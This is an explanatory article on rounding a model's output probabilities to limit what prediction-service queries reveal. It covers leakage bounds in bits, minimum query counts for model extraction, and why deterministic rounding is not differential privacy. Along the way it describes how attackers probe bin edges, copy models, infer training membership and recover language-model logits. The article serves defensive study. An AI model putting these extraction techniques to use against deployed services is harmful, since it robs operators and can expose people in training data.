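# Rounding a model's output probabilities to limit what queries reveal: how many levels to return and what accuracy is lost

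## What a prediction service reveals and why its answers get rounded

Output rounding means reporting a machine learning model's probabilities with fewer digits than the model computed. For example, a company that screens email might run a model that puts the chance of phishing at 0.04431519, and tell the customer 0.044, 0.0, or only that the message looks ordinary. Companies do this because anyone who can send inputs to a model and read the exact probabilities can use them to copy the model, learn about the people whose records trained it, or disguise a message so that it passes the filter. Rounding gives attackers less information, but it also withholds information from honest customers. A customer who wants to hold back every message with a phishing risk above 3% cannot do so when 4% and 1% are both reported as 0.0.

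The usual setting for rounding is a prediction service, which keeps a model on its operator's computers and answers queries over the internet, often for a fee. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five such services, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO. All but PredictionIO returned probabilities along with the predicted class. Amazon and Google did not let anyone download the model, so an outsider had only its answers to work from.

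### Logits, softmax and the confidence vector

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Take an email filter with three: ordinary, advertising and phishing. For each message the model first computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the three logits are 2.0, 1.2 and −0.7. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

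p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. The three exponentials are 7.389, 3.320 and 0.497. Dividing each by their sum, 11.206, gives roughly 0.659, 0.296 and 0.044. This list of probabilities, one per class, is the confidence vector. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, in this case "ordinary". A language model does the same calculation, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a class. Language model services usually report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which in the example are −0.416, −1.216 and −3.116.

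Anyone who has the exact softmax probabilities can recover the logits, up to a constant added to all of them. Dividing one probability by another cancels the total that softmax divides by, so the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the gap between the two logits: ln(0.65939813 / 0.29628668) = 0.8, which is 2.0 minus 1.2. The logits are computed directly from the model's parameters. In logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier, each exact answer gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters, as Tramèr and colleagues point out.

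### The querying attacker and the four aims

In most of this literature, the attacker queries the service as any other customer would, without breaking into it. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive predictions, either labels or confidences. It uses "black-box" for attacks by someone with little or no other knowledge of the system. The attacker chooses the inputs and may use each answer to pick the next one. These answers are the only information they are sure to have, though they may guess more, such as the type of model, and some operators publish summary statistics about the training data. Attackers are limited by their query budget, which is the number of queries they can afford or the operator allows. In 2016, a thousand queries on BigML cost between $0.10 and $5, so money was not much of an obstacle.

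An operator can run a prediction service without meaning to. According to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, the security company Proofpoint's email filter left its model's output scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. NIST reports that they then trained a model to imitate the filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real filter.

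Attackers want different things from the answers, and four aims come up again and again.

An attacker can use a prediction service's answers to copy its model, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a survey of the subject, counts both cloning a model's behaviour and recovering its architecture, training settings or parameters as stealing. With a copy, or surrogate, the attacker avoids paying query fees and can practise further attacks on it.

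An attacker may also want to learn about data. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. Revealing this alone can be damaging, for example if the training set was a study of patients with a rare disease. Model inversion means inferring the content of an input that the attacker has never seen. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a person's name and the confidences returned by a facial recognition model to recover a recognisable picture of that person's face.

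A third aim, which the security literature calls evasion, is to alter an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might repeatedly reword a message and keep each change that lowers its spam score. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use confidences or logits, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

The last concerns language models, whose token probabilities can contain information about things the operator keeps private, such as the width of the network's internal layers or the text of a hidden prompt.

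In several of these attacks, the attacker makes a small change to an input and watches which way the answer moves. Rounding interferes most directly with this step. Suppose an edit to the example email raises its phishing logit from −0.7 to −0.6, which raises the phishing probability from 0.0443 to 0.0487. At three decimals the attacker sees the probability rise from 0.044 to 0.049. At one decimal the service returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0 both times, and the attacker learns only that no probability crossed a bin edge, the exact value at which a rounded output jumps to the next. A slightly larger edit would push the phishing probability past 0.05 and change the answer from 0.0 to 0.1. An attacker can learn a good deal by searching for such jumps.

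A few answers with one decimal each are enough to reveal the rounding, so defenders should plan for an adaptive attacker, who knows that the outputs are rounded and changes method accordingly. NIST asks for the same standard in its discussion of evasion, a field where defences have repeatedly withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

### From full precision to a bare label

Rounding, one of several ways an operator can return less information, moves each probability to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, Δ. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses this definition for model outputs in general, with Δ = 10^−p for rounding to p decimal places, so two decimals give a step of 0.01. The values a rounded probability can take are its levels. A step of 0.1 gives eleven levels, from 0.0 to 1.0.

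Binning is a more general form of rounding. The operator divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, of equal width or not, and reports which interval the probability falls in. The operator may name the intervals, for example "low" or "high". Rounding is the case where all the bins have equal width except those at 0 and 1, which are half as wide. Top-K truncation reports the K largest probabilities without rounding them and omits the others. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a ten-class model that reports only its three highest scores. The most restrictive option is label-only access, where the service names the predicted class and gives no probabilities.

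For the example email, the answers look like this:

| What the service returns | Ordinary | Advertising | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (first eight decimals) | 0.65939813 | 0.29628668 | 0.04431519 |
| Three decimals, Δ = 0.001 | 0.659 | 0.296 | 0.044 |
| One decimal, Δ = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Label only | predicted class | – | – |

The gap between the first two logits shows how much information is lost at each step. At full precision, the gap is 0.8. Three decimals determine it to within 0.003, which is close enough for many purposes. One decimal narrows it only to between about 0.62 and 1.10, and the label shows only that it is positive. Rounding to one decimal loses even more information about the phishing entry, which becomes 0.0, as it would if the true probability were one in a million. The entries in the three-decimal row add up to 0.999 instead of 1.

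An operator can round each probability to fewer digits, truncate the list to return fewer probabilities, or do both, so the options don't quite fit on one scale from revealing everything to revealing almost nothing. A top probability returned alone with sixteen digits is more precise than a full vector rounded to one decimal, but the vector includes the other classes. Which output helps an attacker more depends on the attack.

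*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the term "confidence-masking" for defences that lower the precision of the confidences, return only the top K, or perturb them to mislead the attacker. Random noise is a common form of perturbation. If the service draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can get a new sample by repeating the query, whereas a deterministic model's rounded answer stays the same.

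Operators like these measures because they are easy to apply. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, masking acts on the finished prediction vector, needs no retraining and doesn't change the model's accuracy. Rounding preserves accuracy only if the service picks the label before it rounds. To one decimal place, probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 both become 0.5, so a customer who has only the rounded vector can't tell which label was more likely.

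### Rounded answers and compressed weights

Output rounding is different from weight quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. Weight quantisation changes the model and therefore every probability it computes, usually by a little, whereas output rounding changes only the probabilities that the service returns. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) likewise describes output rounding as reducing the precision of the returned outputs while leaving the parameters unchanged.

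Rounding a model's output probabilities is independent of quantising its weights. A service can return probabilities with one digit or sixteen, whether the model's weights are 8-bit or full-precision. *DivQAT* (2025) aims to protect image classifiers with quantised weights against model extraction, which would be unnecessary if low-precision weights already prevented it. The paper lists truncating probability scores separately, among existing defences.

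### Every service already rounds

A computer stores a probability in a finite number of bits and a service prints it with a finite number of digits, so every answer is already rounded, and the operator chooses how much. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 BigML gave confidences to 5 decimal places (Δ = 0.00001) and Amazon gave values with 16 significant digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 16 digits, so Amazon was returning practically all the precision its machines had computed. In the paper's tests on one family of classifiers, rounding to 5 decimal places did nothing to hinder copying.

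OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends in *Input threats* that operators present confidence with the least detail the task needs, by rounding it, giving coarse ranges or leaving it out. It recommends keeping detail to a minimum even where users depend on confidence, as in medical decision support. OWASP also warns that attackers can estimate the hidden confidence by submitting many similar inputs, and advises operators to test how much protection they are getting rather than assume it.

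Researchers disagree about how much rounding helps. Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding steps from 0.001 to 0.1 against their own face-recovery attack, found that the coarser ones defeated it, and called rounding a "simple-but-effective countermeasure". They noted that they had not tried an attack adapted to rounding. Ten years later, *DivQAT* dismisses truncating scores as too simple to stop the best model-stealing attacks, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* concludes that restricting output precision does not, on its own, generally prevent an attacker from recovering a model's parameters. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different aims and different attackers. Fredrikson and colleagues used an attack that took no account of rounding, on a model that returned a face's name and a score,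 while the two later papers are about copying models.

So an operator needs to find out how coarse the output must be to substantially hinder an attacker who knows about the rounding, and what honest users lose at that level. Both answers depend on the model and on what the operator is worried about.

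## How many bits a rounded answer can carry

Rounding limits how many different answers a service can give, and therefore how much one answer can reveal. An operator can calculate this limit from the rounding step and the number of classes, without knowing the attack. The limit implies a minimum number of queries for recovering a model's parameters, but it protects the people in the training data much less.

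### The quantiser and its error

A quantiser is any rule that replaces a continuous value with one of a limited set of levels. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, describe a quantiser by its intervals and the level it returns for each. A quantiser is uniform if its levels are equally spaced and each interval edge lies midway between adjacent levels. Rounding a probability to two decimals is a uniform quantiser with 101 levels and interval edges at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on.

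A rounded value is never more than Δ/2 from the true one. If the errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their mean square is Δ²/12, so a typical error is about 0.29Δ. At two decimals, Δ is 0.01, so the largest error is 0.005 and a typical one is about 0.003.

Gray (2015) traces the Δ²/12 formula back to 1898 in *A Partial Hstry of Losy Compression* and lists its requirements, including small steps and a smooth distribution of values. Classifier outputs often violate the smoothness condition because so many of them are close to 0 or 1. For example, a probability of 0.9999 rounds to 1.00 with an error of only 0.0001. Gray also warns against treating the error as random noise, since the input determines it. An attacker can exploit this because changing an input slightly changes the rounding error in a regular way.

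### Equal steps in probability are unequal steps in logits

An attacker who wants a model's parameters cares about logits more than probabilities. In a model with two classes, the gap z between the two logits and the probability p of the first class are related by

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A small change dp in the probability therefore corresponds to a change in z of

dz = dp / (p(1 − p))

With more than two classes, the same formula gives the change in one class's logit when the other logits stay fixed. At p = 0.5 the denominator is 0.25, so a 0.01 change in probability changes the logit by 0.04. At p = 0.99 the denominator is 0.0099, and the same change moves the logit by about 1.

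The table gives the width of individual bins, measured in logits:

| Bin containing | One decimal | Two decimals | Three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| p = 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| p = 0.99 | no upper limit | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Logit at which the top bin starts | 2.94 | 5.29 | 7.60 |

Rounding to two decimals preserves fairly fine differences between inputs the model is unsure about but erases differences between inputs it is sure about. Every logit gap above 5.29 gives 1.00, whether the true probability is 0.996 or 0.9999999. The same happens near 0. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.005 or more, so the rest all round to 0.00.

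*Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on a classifier that sorts images into 100 kinds. The edges of its equal-width probability bins bunch together around zero when plotted on a logit scale.

### Other places to put the bin edges

An operator can instead round the log-probability. A fixed step in the logarithm is a fixed ratio in the probability, so with a step of 0.1, neighbouring levels differ by about 10.5% whether the probability is near one in two or one in a million. This keeps small probabilities distinct that ordinary rounding would merge into 0.00. Near 1, rounding the logarithm has almost the same effect as rounding the probability, because the logarithm of p is very close to p − 1. A service that rounds log-probabilities to two decimals therefore reports rare tokens in detail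 but still merges 0.996 with 0.9999.

Rounding the logit itself gives the same resolution everywhere, which suits an attacker who is solving for parameters, because the logit is the quantity they want. The logit has no upper or lower limit, so the operator has to cut the scale off somewhere. For example, steps of 0.1 from −8 to 8 take 161 levels. Gray and Neuhoff credit the engineer William Bennett with the general point that any quantiser with unequal steps is equivalent to applying a smooth function, rounding uniformly and then undoing the function.

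Equal-mass bins are set so that each receives the same share of the queries. *Quantizing for maximum output entropy* starts from the fact that the average information a quantised value carries about the original equals the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is highest when all levels are equally common, so for a given number of bins, equal-mass bins reveal the most about the hidden probability on ordinary traffic, which is undesirable in a defence.

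Equal-mass bins can also serve customers badly. Suppose 95% of an email filter's messages have a phishing risk below 1%. With ten equal-mass bins, all nine edges lie below 1%, and a message at 2% gets the same answer as a message at 98%. Similarly, in Patel and colleagues' image classifier, a single equal-mass bin covered the whole region in which the model was uncertain. They chose edges to retain as much information as possible about the correct class, which put many edges in that region. Levels chosen to minimise squared error cluster less heavily around common values than equal-mass bins do. According to Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, when there are many levels their density should grow as the cube root of the density of the values.

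An operator who knows what customers do with the scores can put the bin edges at their decision thresholds. If customers hold messages above 3% and delete those above 50%, three bins are enough for both decisions. Customers who act at 10% cannot tell from those bins which messages between 3% and 50% to act on.

### Counting the answers

In a two-class classifier, one probability determines the other, so rounding to one decimal allows only 11 answers. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Two decimals allow 101 answers, which raises the maximum to about 6.7 bits.

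With more classes the count takes a little more work, because the entries have to sum to one. Write the step as 1/N, so that N is 10 for one decimal and 100 for two. A confidence vector is then a way of sharing out N equal units among K classes. Put the N units in a row and insert K − 1 dividers, with the units before the first divider going to the first class, and so on. Units and dividers take up N + K − 1 places, and choosing which places hold dividers fixes the vector. The number of vectors is therefore

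C(N + K − 1, K − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Reznik (2010), in *Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions*, uses the same grid and the same count to compress probability distributions. For the email filter with three classes, one decimal gives C(12, 2) = 66 possible answers.

The limits in bits per answer are as follows:

| Number of classes | Label only | One decimal | Two decimals | Three decimals |
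|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16.5 | 42.0 | 71.3 |

These figures assume that the rounded probabilities sum to one. If a service rounds each probability separately, the sum can differ from one, and the limit for ten classes at one decimal rises from 16.5 bits to about 19.5.

The same rounding rule, such as "round to two decimals", thus lets different models reveal very different amounts of information. In Reznik's approximation for fine grids, (K − 1) log₂ N − log₂ (K − 1)!, every extra decimal adds about 3.3 bits for each class after the first. That is 3.3 bits for a classifier with two classes and about 30 for one with ten. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, two decimals allow roughly 480 bits, compared with 10 for the label.

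With many classes, an operator can reduce the bits in each answer more by returning fewer probabilities than by dropping a decimal. Suppose a ten-class service returns only the winning class and its probability to two decimals. The top probability can't be below 0.10, which leaves 91 levels for each of ten labels, or 910 possible answers. That is 9.8 bits, well below the 16.5 bits of a full vector at one decimal.

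### Why the count limits the leakage

Quantitative information flow is the branch of security research that measures how much a program's output reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, bases the measure on the secret's vulnerability V, the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before the attacker sees any output, the best guess is the most probable value, so V is the probability of that value. Min-entropy is −log₂ V. The leakage is the amount by which an output lowers the min-entropy, or equivalently log₂ of the factor by which it raises V.

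Suppose the secret is the parameters of a prediction service's model. Once the attacker has chosen a query, the parameters determine which of L possible rounded answers the service returns. The attacker can prepare one best guess at the parameters for each answer, and each guess has at most probability V of being right before the attacker sees the answer. Adding these probabilities over the L answers shows that the attacker's chance of success after seeing the answer is at most L × V. One answer therefore multiplies the attacker's chance by at most L, so it leaks at most log₂ L bits.

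If a million models are equally likely, for example, an attacker's first guess is right with probability one in a million. An answer rounded to one of 11 levels can raise this to at most 11 in a million. Smith shows that with L levels, the leakage is exactly log₂ L bits when all secrets are equally likely and every answer is possible. This is also the service's channel capacity, the most Shannon information one answer could carry under any distribution of secrets.

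The limit also covers attackers who want something smaller than the whole secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage as the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, such as one parameter or one record in the training set. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) gives the formula, in which x is the secret and y the answer:

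maximal leakage = log Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

Every term in the sum is at most 1, and there is one term per possible answer, so the total can't exceed the number of answers. It equals that number when the service is deterministic, and randomness in the service can lower it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves the same upper limit when the attacker's payoff is any non-negative function of the probability they assigned to the true value, including one that rewards coming close to certainty.

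The limit grows in proportion to the number of queries. T answers with L levels each can form at most L^T different sequences, so together they carry at most T log₂ L bits. This limit holds even if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, because those answers already determine the choice. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that limits on maximal leakage add up over successive adaptive observations. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the corresponding result for Shannon information to analyze attacks on language models.

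How close an attacker gets to the limit depends on the queries. Smith contrasts testing whether a secret equals a guess with testing whether it is larger. Either test has two outcomes, so it can reveal at most one bit. Ten equality tests can separate the possible secrets into only 11 groups, whereas ten well-chosen larger-than tests can separate them into 1,024. An attacker who picks inputs near a bin edge is doing something like the larger-than tests, because each answer rules out a large share of the remaining models.

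### The fewest queries that could recover a model

Dividing the number of bits an attacker needs by the most that one answer can carry gives a minimum number of queries. For example, a logistic regression with two classes and 100 input features has 101 parameters, one weight per feature and a constant. An attacker who wants each parameter to 20 bits, which means picking it out of about a million equally likely values, needs 2,020 bits in total.

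An answer rounded to two decimals carries at most 6.66 bits, so the attacker needs at least 304 answers to recover the parameters. The minimum rises to 584 with one decimal and to 2,020 if the service returns only labels. With exact probabilities, 101 answers are enough, because each supplies one linear equation.

The minimum is sharp in this example. After 300 answers at two decimals, the attacker's chance of getting every parameter right is at most about one in six million. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version based on Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns average uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For an attacker who needs to succeed only half the time, that version requires only 152 answers. The figure is lower because Fano's inequality can greatly understate the error rate. Smith gives an example in which a program reveals 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. The inequality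 guarantees only that a guesser fails at least 81% of the time, but the true failure rate is above 99.999999%.

Attackers can sometimes get close to the minimum, so real attacks won't necessarily need many times that number of queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applies the same division to a language model service that returns only the chosen token but lets users add a number to a token's logit (logit bias). If an attacker can adjust up to 300 tokens at a time, recovering logits to between 6 and 23 bits takes at least 1.5 to 3.6 queries per logit. The paper's best attack needed only about one more.

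The paper's calculation treats all logit values in a range as equally likely, which is unrealistic, as the paper notes. The logistic regression example has the same weakness. Real parameters tend to cluster, so an attacker who knows roughly where they lie needs fewer bits. Many attackers don't need the parameters, only a surrogate that usually gives the same predictions, and experiments give a better idea of how many queries that takes. Even the calculated minimum would have been cheap at BigML's 2016 prices, at most about $1.50 for 304 answers and about $10 for 2,020 labels.

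### Why most answers carry less

An answer reaches the limit only if the attacker considers every level equally likely beforehand. Models are often confident, and Patel and colleagues note that deep neural networks are frequently overconfident. Suppose a two-class classifier's output, rounded to one decimal, is 0.0 for 45% of inputs, 1.0 for another 45%, and evenly spread over the nine levels in between for the rest. The entropy of the output is about 1.7 bits, half the limit of 3.5. Patel and colleagues tested 2 to 16 levels on their image classifier. With bins of equal probability width, they found that the output carried little information about the logit even as they added levels.

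Querying an obvious phishing message reveals even less, and an attacker who already knows that the filter will return 1.0 learns nothing about the model. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives an extreme case from password checking. One guess at a random 64-bit password has two possible outcomes, so its capacity is one bit, but on average it reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits because the attacker can be almost certain that the guess will fail.

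Operators can't rely on this difference, because attackers choose their own inputs. An attacker can skip the obvious messages and send ones that are difficult to classify, where the rounded probability is hard to predict and the bins are narrow in logits. The average over honest traffic may therefore greatly understate how much information an attacker gets per query.

A low average leakage can also include rare but complete disclosures. Smith describes a program that prints a secret number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. For a random 64-bit secret, the average Shannon leakage is only about 8.2 bits, but the attacker learns the whole secret one time in eight. By Smith's own measure, the program leaks about 61 bits.

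### When one bit is enough

Recovering a model takes thousands of bits, so an attacker limited to a few bits per answer must send many queries. Membership inference has only two possible results, so one bit can settle whether a patient's record was in the training set if the attacker considers both results equally likely. An answer rounded to two decimals can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most 101, and a label with two classes can multiply it by at most 2. Neither limit restricts an attacker whose chance is already 50%, because doubling it gives 100%.

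One label can expose a person only if the attacker finds a query whose answer depends on that person's record. Such a query may be hard to find, but the bit count can't rule out the exposure. Whether rounding helps in practice depends on how much one record changes the model's outputs relative to the bin width, which only an experiment on the model can show.

### Why rounding is not differential privacy

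Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee designed for this problem. Its basic form requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible output by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. When ε is small, an observer can infer little more about a person from the output than if that person's record had been left out. The output can still reveal a good deal about someone. For example, if a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an observer who knows that a person smokes can infer that the person has a higher risk of cancer.

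Deterministic rounding doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a model trained with a certain patient's record gives some input a probability of 0.5451, and the model trained without it gives 0.5449. Rounded to two decimals, the first returns 0.55 and the second 0.54. The answer 0.55 therefore has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, and no finite factor can bound that ratio. An attacker who knows the rest of the training data and can reproduce the training can tell from this one answer whether the patient's record was included. A looser version of the definition allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ, but here δ would have to be 1.

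Coarser rounding reduces the number of inputs for which a single training record can change the answer, but does not eliminate them. If two training sets lead the service to answer a query differently, one set can be turned into the other by adding or removing one record at a time. If training involves no randomness, the answer must change at one of these steps, where the two training sets differ by a single record. The same argument applies to a service that returns only labels.

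Some kinds of random rounding can fix this. *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) studies a setting where many users help train a shared model by sending in rounded updates. Rounding each value up or down at random between fixed levels is not enough, because 0.544 could only become 0.54 or 0.55, so a result of 0.56 would rule it out. The paper's method first extends the range of levels beyond the range of the data. It then keeps a random selection of the levels and rounds each value at random to the nearest kept level above or below it, so distant values can produce the same output.

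An operator could randomise a prediction service's answers in a similar way, but customers would get noisier scores. If the service draws fresh randomness each time, the guarantee weakens with every answer because the values of ε add up, so the operator also needs to limit how many queries each customer can make.

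## When rounded probabilities no longer sum to one

A classifier's exact probabilities sum to one because softmax divides every entry by the same total. Rounding each entry separately can change the sum. Suppose an email filter assigns probabilities of (0.47, 0.36, 0.17) to a message's possible categories, and the service rounds each to one decimal. The customer receives (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), which sums to 1.1.

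The usual fix is to renormalise, dividing each entry by the total so that the sum is one again. Dividing by 1.1 gives about (0.455, 0.364, 0.182), which reduces the total error relative to the original probabilities from 0.10 to 0.03. But none of the new values is a multiple of 0.1, so the service no longer returns only the eleven levels the operator chose.

Renormalising can also make the rounded probabilities less accurate. Probabilities of (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) round to (0.9, 0.0, 0.0), which renormalise to (1.0, 0.0, 0.0). The sum of the absolute errors rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the customer sees the first class reported as certain when the model's output for it was 0.92.

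### What an attacker can infer from the total

An attacker knows that the exact probabilities sum to one, so they can use a total of 1.1 to narrow down each probability. Rounding to one decimal changes an entry by at most 0.05. In the first example, rounding raised the total by 0.1. Any two entries can contribute at most 0.1 together, so the service can't have rounded any of the three down. A reported 0.5 normally means a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but here it means one between 0.45 and 0.50. The other two ranges shrink to 0.35–0.40 and 0.15–0.20, so each of the three is half its usual width.

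The three values also constrain one another. On a plot of the first probability against the second, the exact vectors that round to (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) fill a triangle with one-sixth the area of the region for a typical answer that sums to 1.0. A total of 1.1 therefore gives the attacker about 2.6 more bits of information.

With three classes and probabilities rounded to one decimal, 66 possible answers sum to 1.0. Rounding each probability separately adds 55 answers that sum to 0.9 and 45 that sum to 1.1, for 166 in all. This raises the maximum information one answer can carry from 6.0 bits to 7.4.

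Renormalising hides almost none of this. An attacker who sees 0.4545, 0.3636 and 0.1818 can recognise them as 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11, and recover the rounded values and their total. In this setting, only an output that gives one class a probability of 1 is ambiguous, because (1.0, 0.0, 0.0) could have come from a total of 0.9 or 1.0.

Statistical agencies have the same problem with tables of rounded counts. West, Vecna and Chowdhury (2023), in *Random (Un)rounding*, studied the 2021 Canadian census, which rounded each count up or down at random to an adjacent multiple of 5 but published the exact population of each area. Suppose an area has 48 people and the census gives 20 for each of three age groups. A published 20 means at least 16, so the groups can total 48 only if each has exactly 16 people. West and colleagues recovered 624 exact counts with this kind of reasoning. They looked for groups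 of counts they could recover without an exact total and found none.

A statistical agency can withhold an exact total, but a prediction service cannot hide that its probabilities should sum to one. An attacker learns less from this total than from a total of counts, because probabilities need not be whole numbers. The known sum narrows the range of possible values for the unrounded probabilities but rarely determines them exactly.

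### How often the total is wrong

With two classes the rounding errors cancel and the total is always one, unless both probabilities lie exactly on a bin edge. With more classes, errors in the total are common. Mosteller, Youtz and Zahn (1967), in *The Distribution of Sums of Rounded Percentages*, found that rounded percentages add up to exactly 100 about three-quarters of the time with three categories and two-thirds of the time with four. For a larger number of categories K, the chance is about

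√(6 / (πK))

This gives 44% for ten classes and 14% for a hundred. *On Rounding Percentages* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1979) later analyzed the pattern mathematically.

The formula above follows from the variance of the rounding errors. When the steps are fine, each error has a variance of about 1/12, measured in squared steps, and Heinrich, Pukelsheim and Wachtel prove that the variance of the total approaches K/12. The total can differ from one only by a whole number of steps, and for large K these deviations follow a bell curve. The chance of no deviation is the curve's height at its centre, 1/√(2πK/12), which simplifies to the formula.

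Happacher and Pukelsheim (2000), in *Rounding probabilities*, compared the theory with 91 tables of votes from the 1996 Russian presidential election, each with 11 categories rounded to a tenth of a percent. The theory predicted that 38 tables would total exactly 100.0%, and 37 did. In their calculations for five classes, the total is right 60% of the time, one step off 40% of the time, and two steps off only about 0.5% of the time.

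Rare deviations from one reveal the most about individual probabilities. With five classes, a total of 1.1 no longer proves that the service rounded every entry up, because four entries could each have risen by 0.05 and the fifth could have fallen. Only a total two steps off, 0.8 or 1.2, would halve the range of possible values for every entry. As classes are added, the total is more likely to differ from one but usually reveals less about any single probability.

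These frequencies may not carry over to a classifier. Happacher and Pukelsheim assume that every mix of probabilities is equally likely, but many models are confident about most inputs. An output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) rounds to (1.0, 0.0, 0.0), which still sums to one. Mosteller and colleagues add the condition that the categories are "not improbable", which a model with hundreds of classes usually violates.

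### Long tails that round to zero

A model with 1,000 classes might give the top class a probability of 0.60 and split the other 0.40 evenly among the remaining 999, or about 0.0004 each. At two decimals, the service returns 0.60 for the top class and 0.00 for everything else. The 999 rounding errors all go in the same direction, so they can't cancel, and the returned values sum to 0.60. Renormalising then divides the top class's 0.60 by that total and gives 1.00. A customer who would have asked a person to check a 60% prediction would see no reason to check this one.

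Softmax outputs inside a neural network can also stop summing to one when they are stored at low precision. In *Softmax Bias Correction for Quantized Generative Models*, Pandey, Fournarakis and colleagues (2023) rounded the attention weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to 8 bits. These weights come from a softmax and determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Up to 99% of them became zero, and their average total fell as low as 0.3. The further the totals fell below one, the more the generator's output differed from that of the full-precision version.

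Pandey and colleagues corrected the totals of rounded weights by adding a constant to every entry. On a small language model, rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 27.7 to 35.0, and the correction lowered it to 30.2. The correction can't restore the differences among entries that rounding has set to zero, because it adds the same amount to each.

Rounding log-probabilities avoids the zeros. With a step of 0.1 in the logarithm, each small class in the 1,000-class example has a log-probability of about −7.82, which rounds to −7.8 and converts back to 0.00041. The top class's probability becomes 0.607, and the total is 1.016.

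Rounding log-probabilities to the nearest 0.1 multiplies each probability by a factor between about 0.951 and 1.051, so the total stays in the same range however many classes there are. Renormalising then does little harm, since it changes each entry by at most about 5%. For the email with probabilities (0.47, 0.36, 0.17), the rounded log-probabilities are −0.8, −1.0 and −1.8, which give probabilities that sum to 0.983.

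### An entry for all the other classes

An operator who omits the small classes can still report their total probability. In the 1,000-class example, the service would return 0.60 for the top class and 0.40 for "all other classes". It adds up the small probabilities before rounding, so they are not each rounded to zero.

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities, provides some evidence for this. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a teacher's 50 highest token probabilities. The students became overconfident, with a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) of 2.2%. Adding a "ghost token" that held the rest of the probability cut this to 0.4%. Sharing the remainder equally among all the tokens in the vocabulary also gave 0.4%,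 but the real remainder is spread very unevenly, and these students predicted text less well than those trained with no fix.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses the same kind of entry with the top 20 tokens, because renormalising would inflate their probabilities and discard the tail. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) proves that a student trained only on renormalised top-K probabilities gets no signal about how much probability the tail should hold, since renormalising preserves only the ratios between the included tokens' probabilities.

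An "all other classes" entry can also help an attacker, who may use distillation to train a surrogate. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, the ghost token closed 59% of the gap in prediction quality between student models trained on plain text and those trained on the teacher's full distribution, compared with 5% for the top 50 tokens alone. Those probabilities were not coarsely rounded, so the benefit to a copier may be smaller at one or two decimals. Renormalising a truncated list conceals information that the extra entry would reveal, but it misleads customers about the model's confidence.

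### Zeros and ties

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the service rounds that probability to 0.00, the loss is infinite, and so is the average over any set of predictions that includes it. Renormalising doesn't help, because zero divided by the total is still zero.

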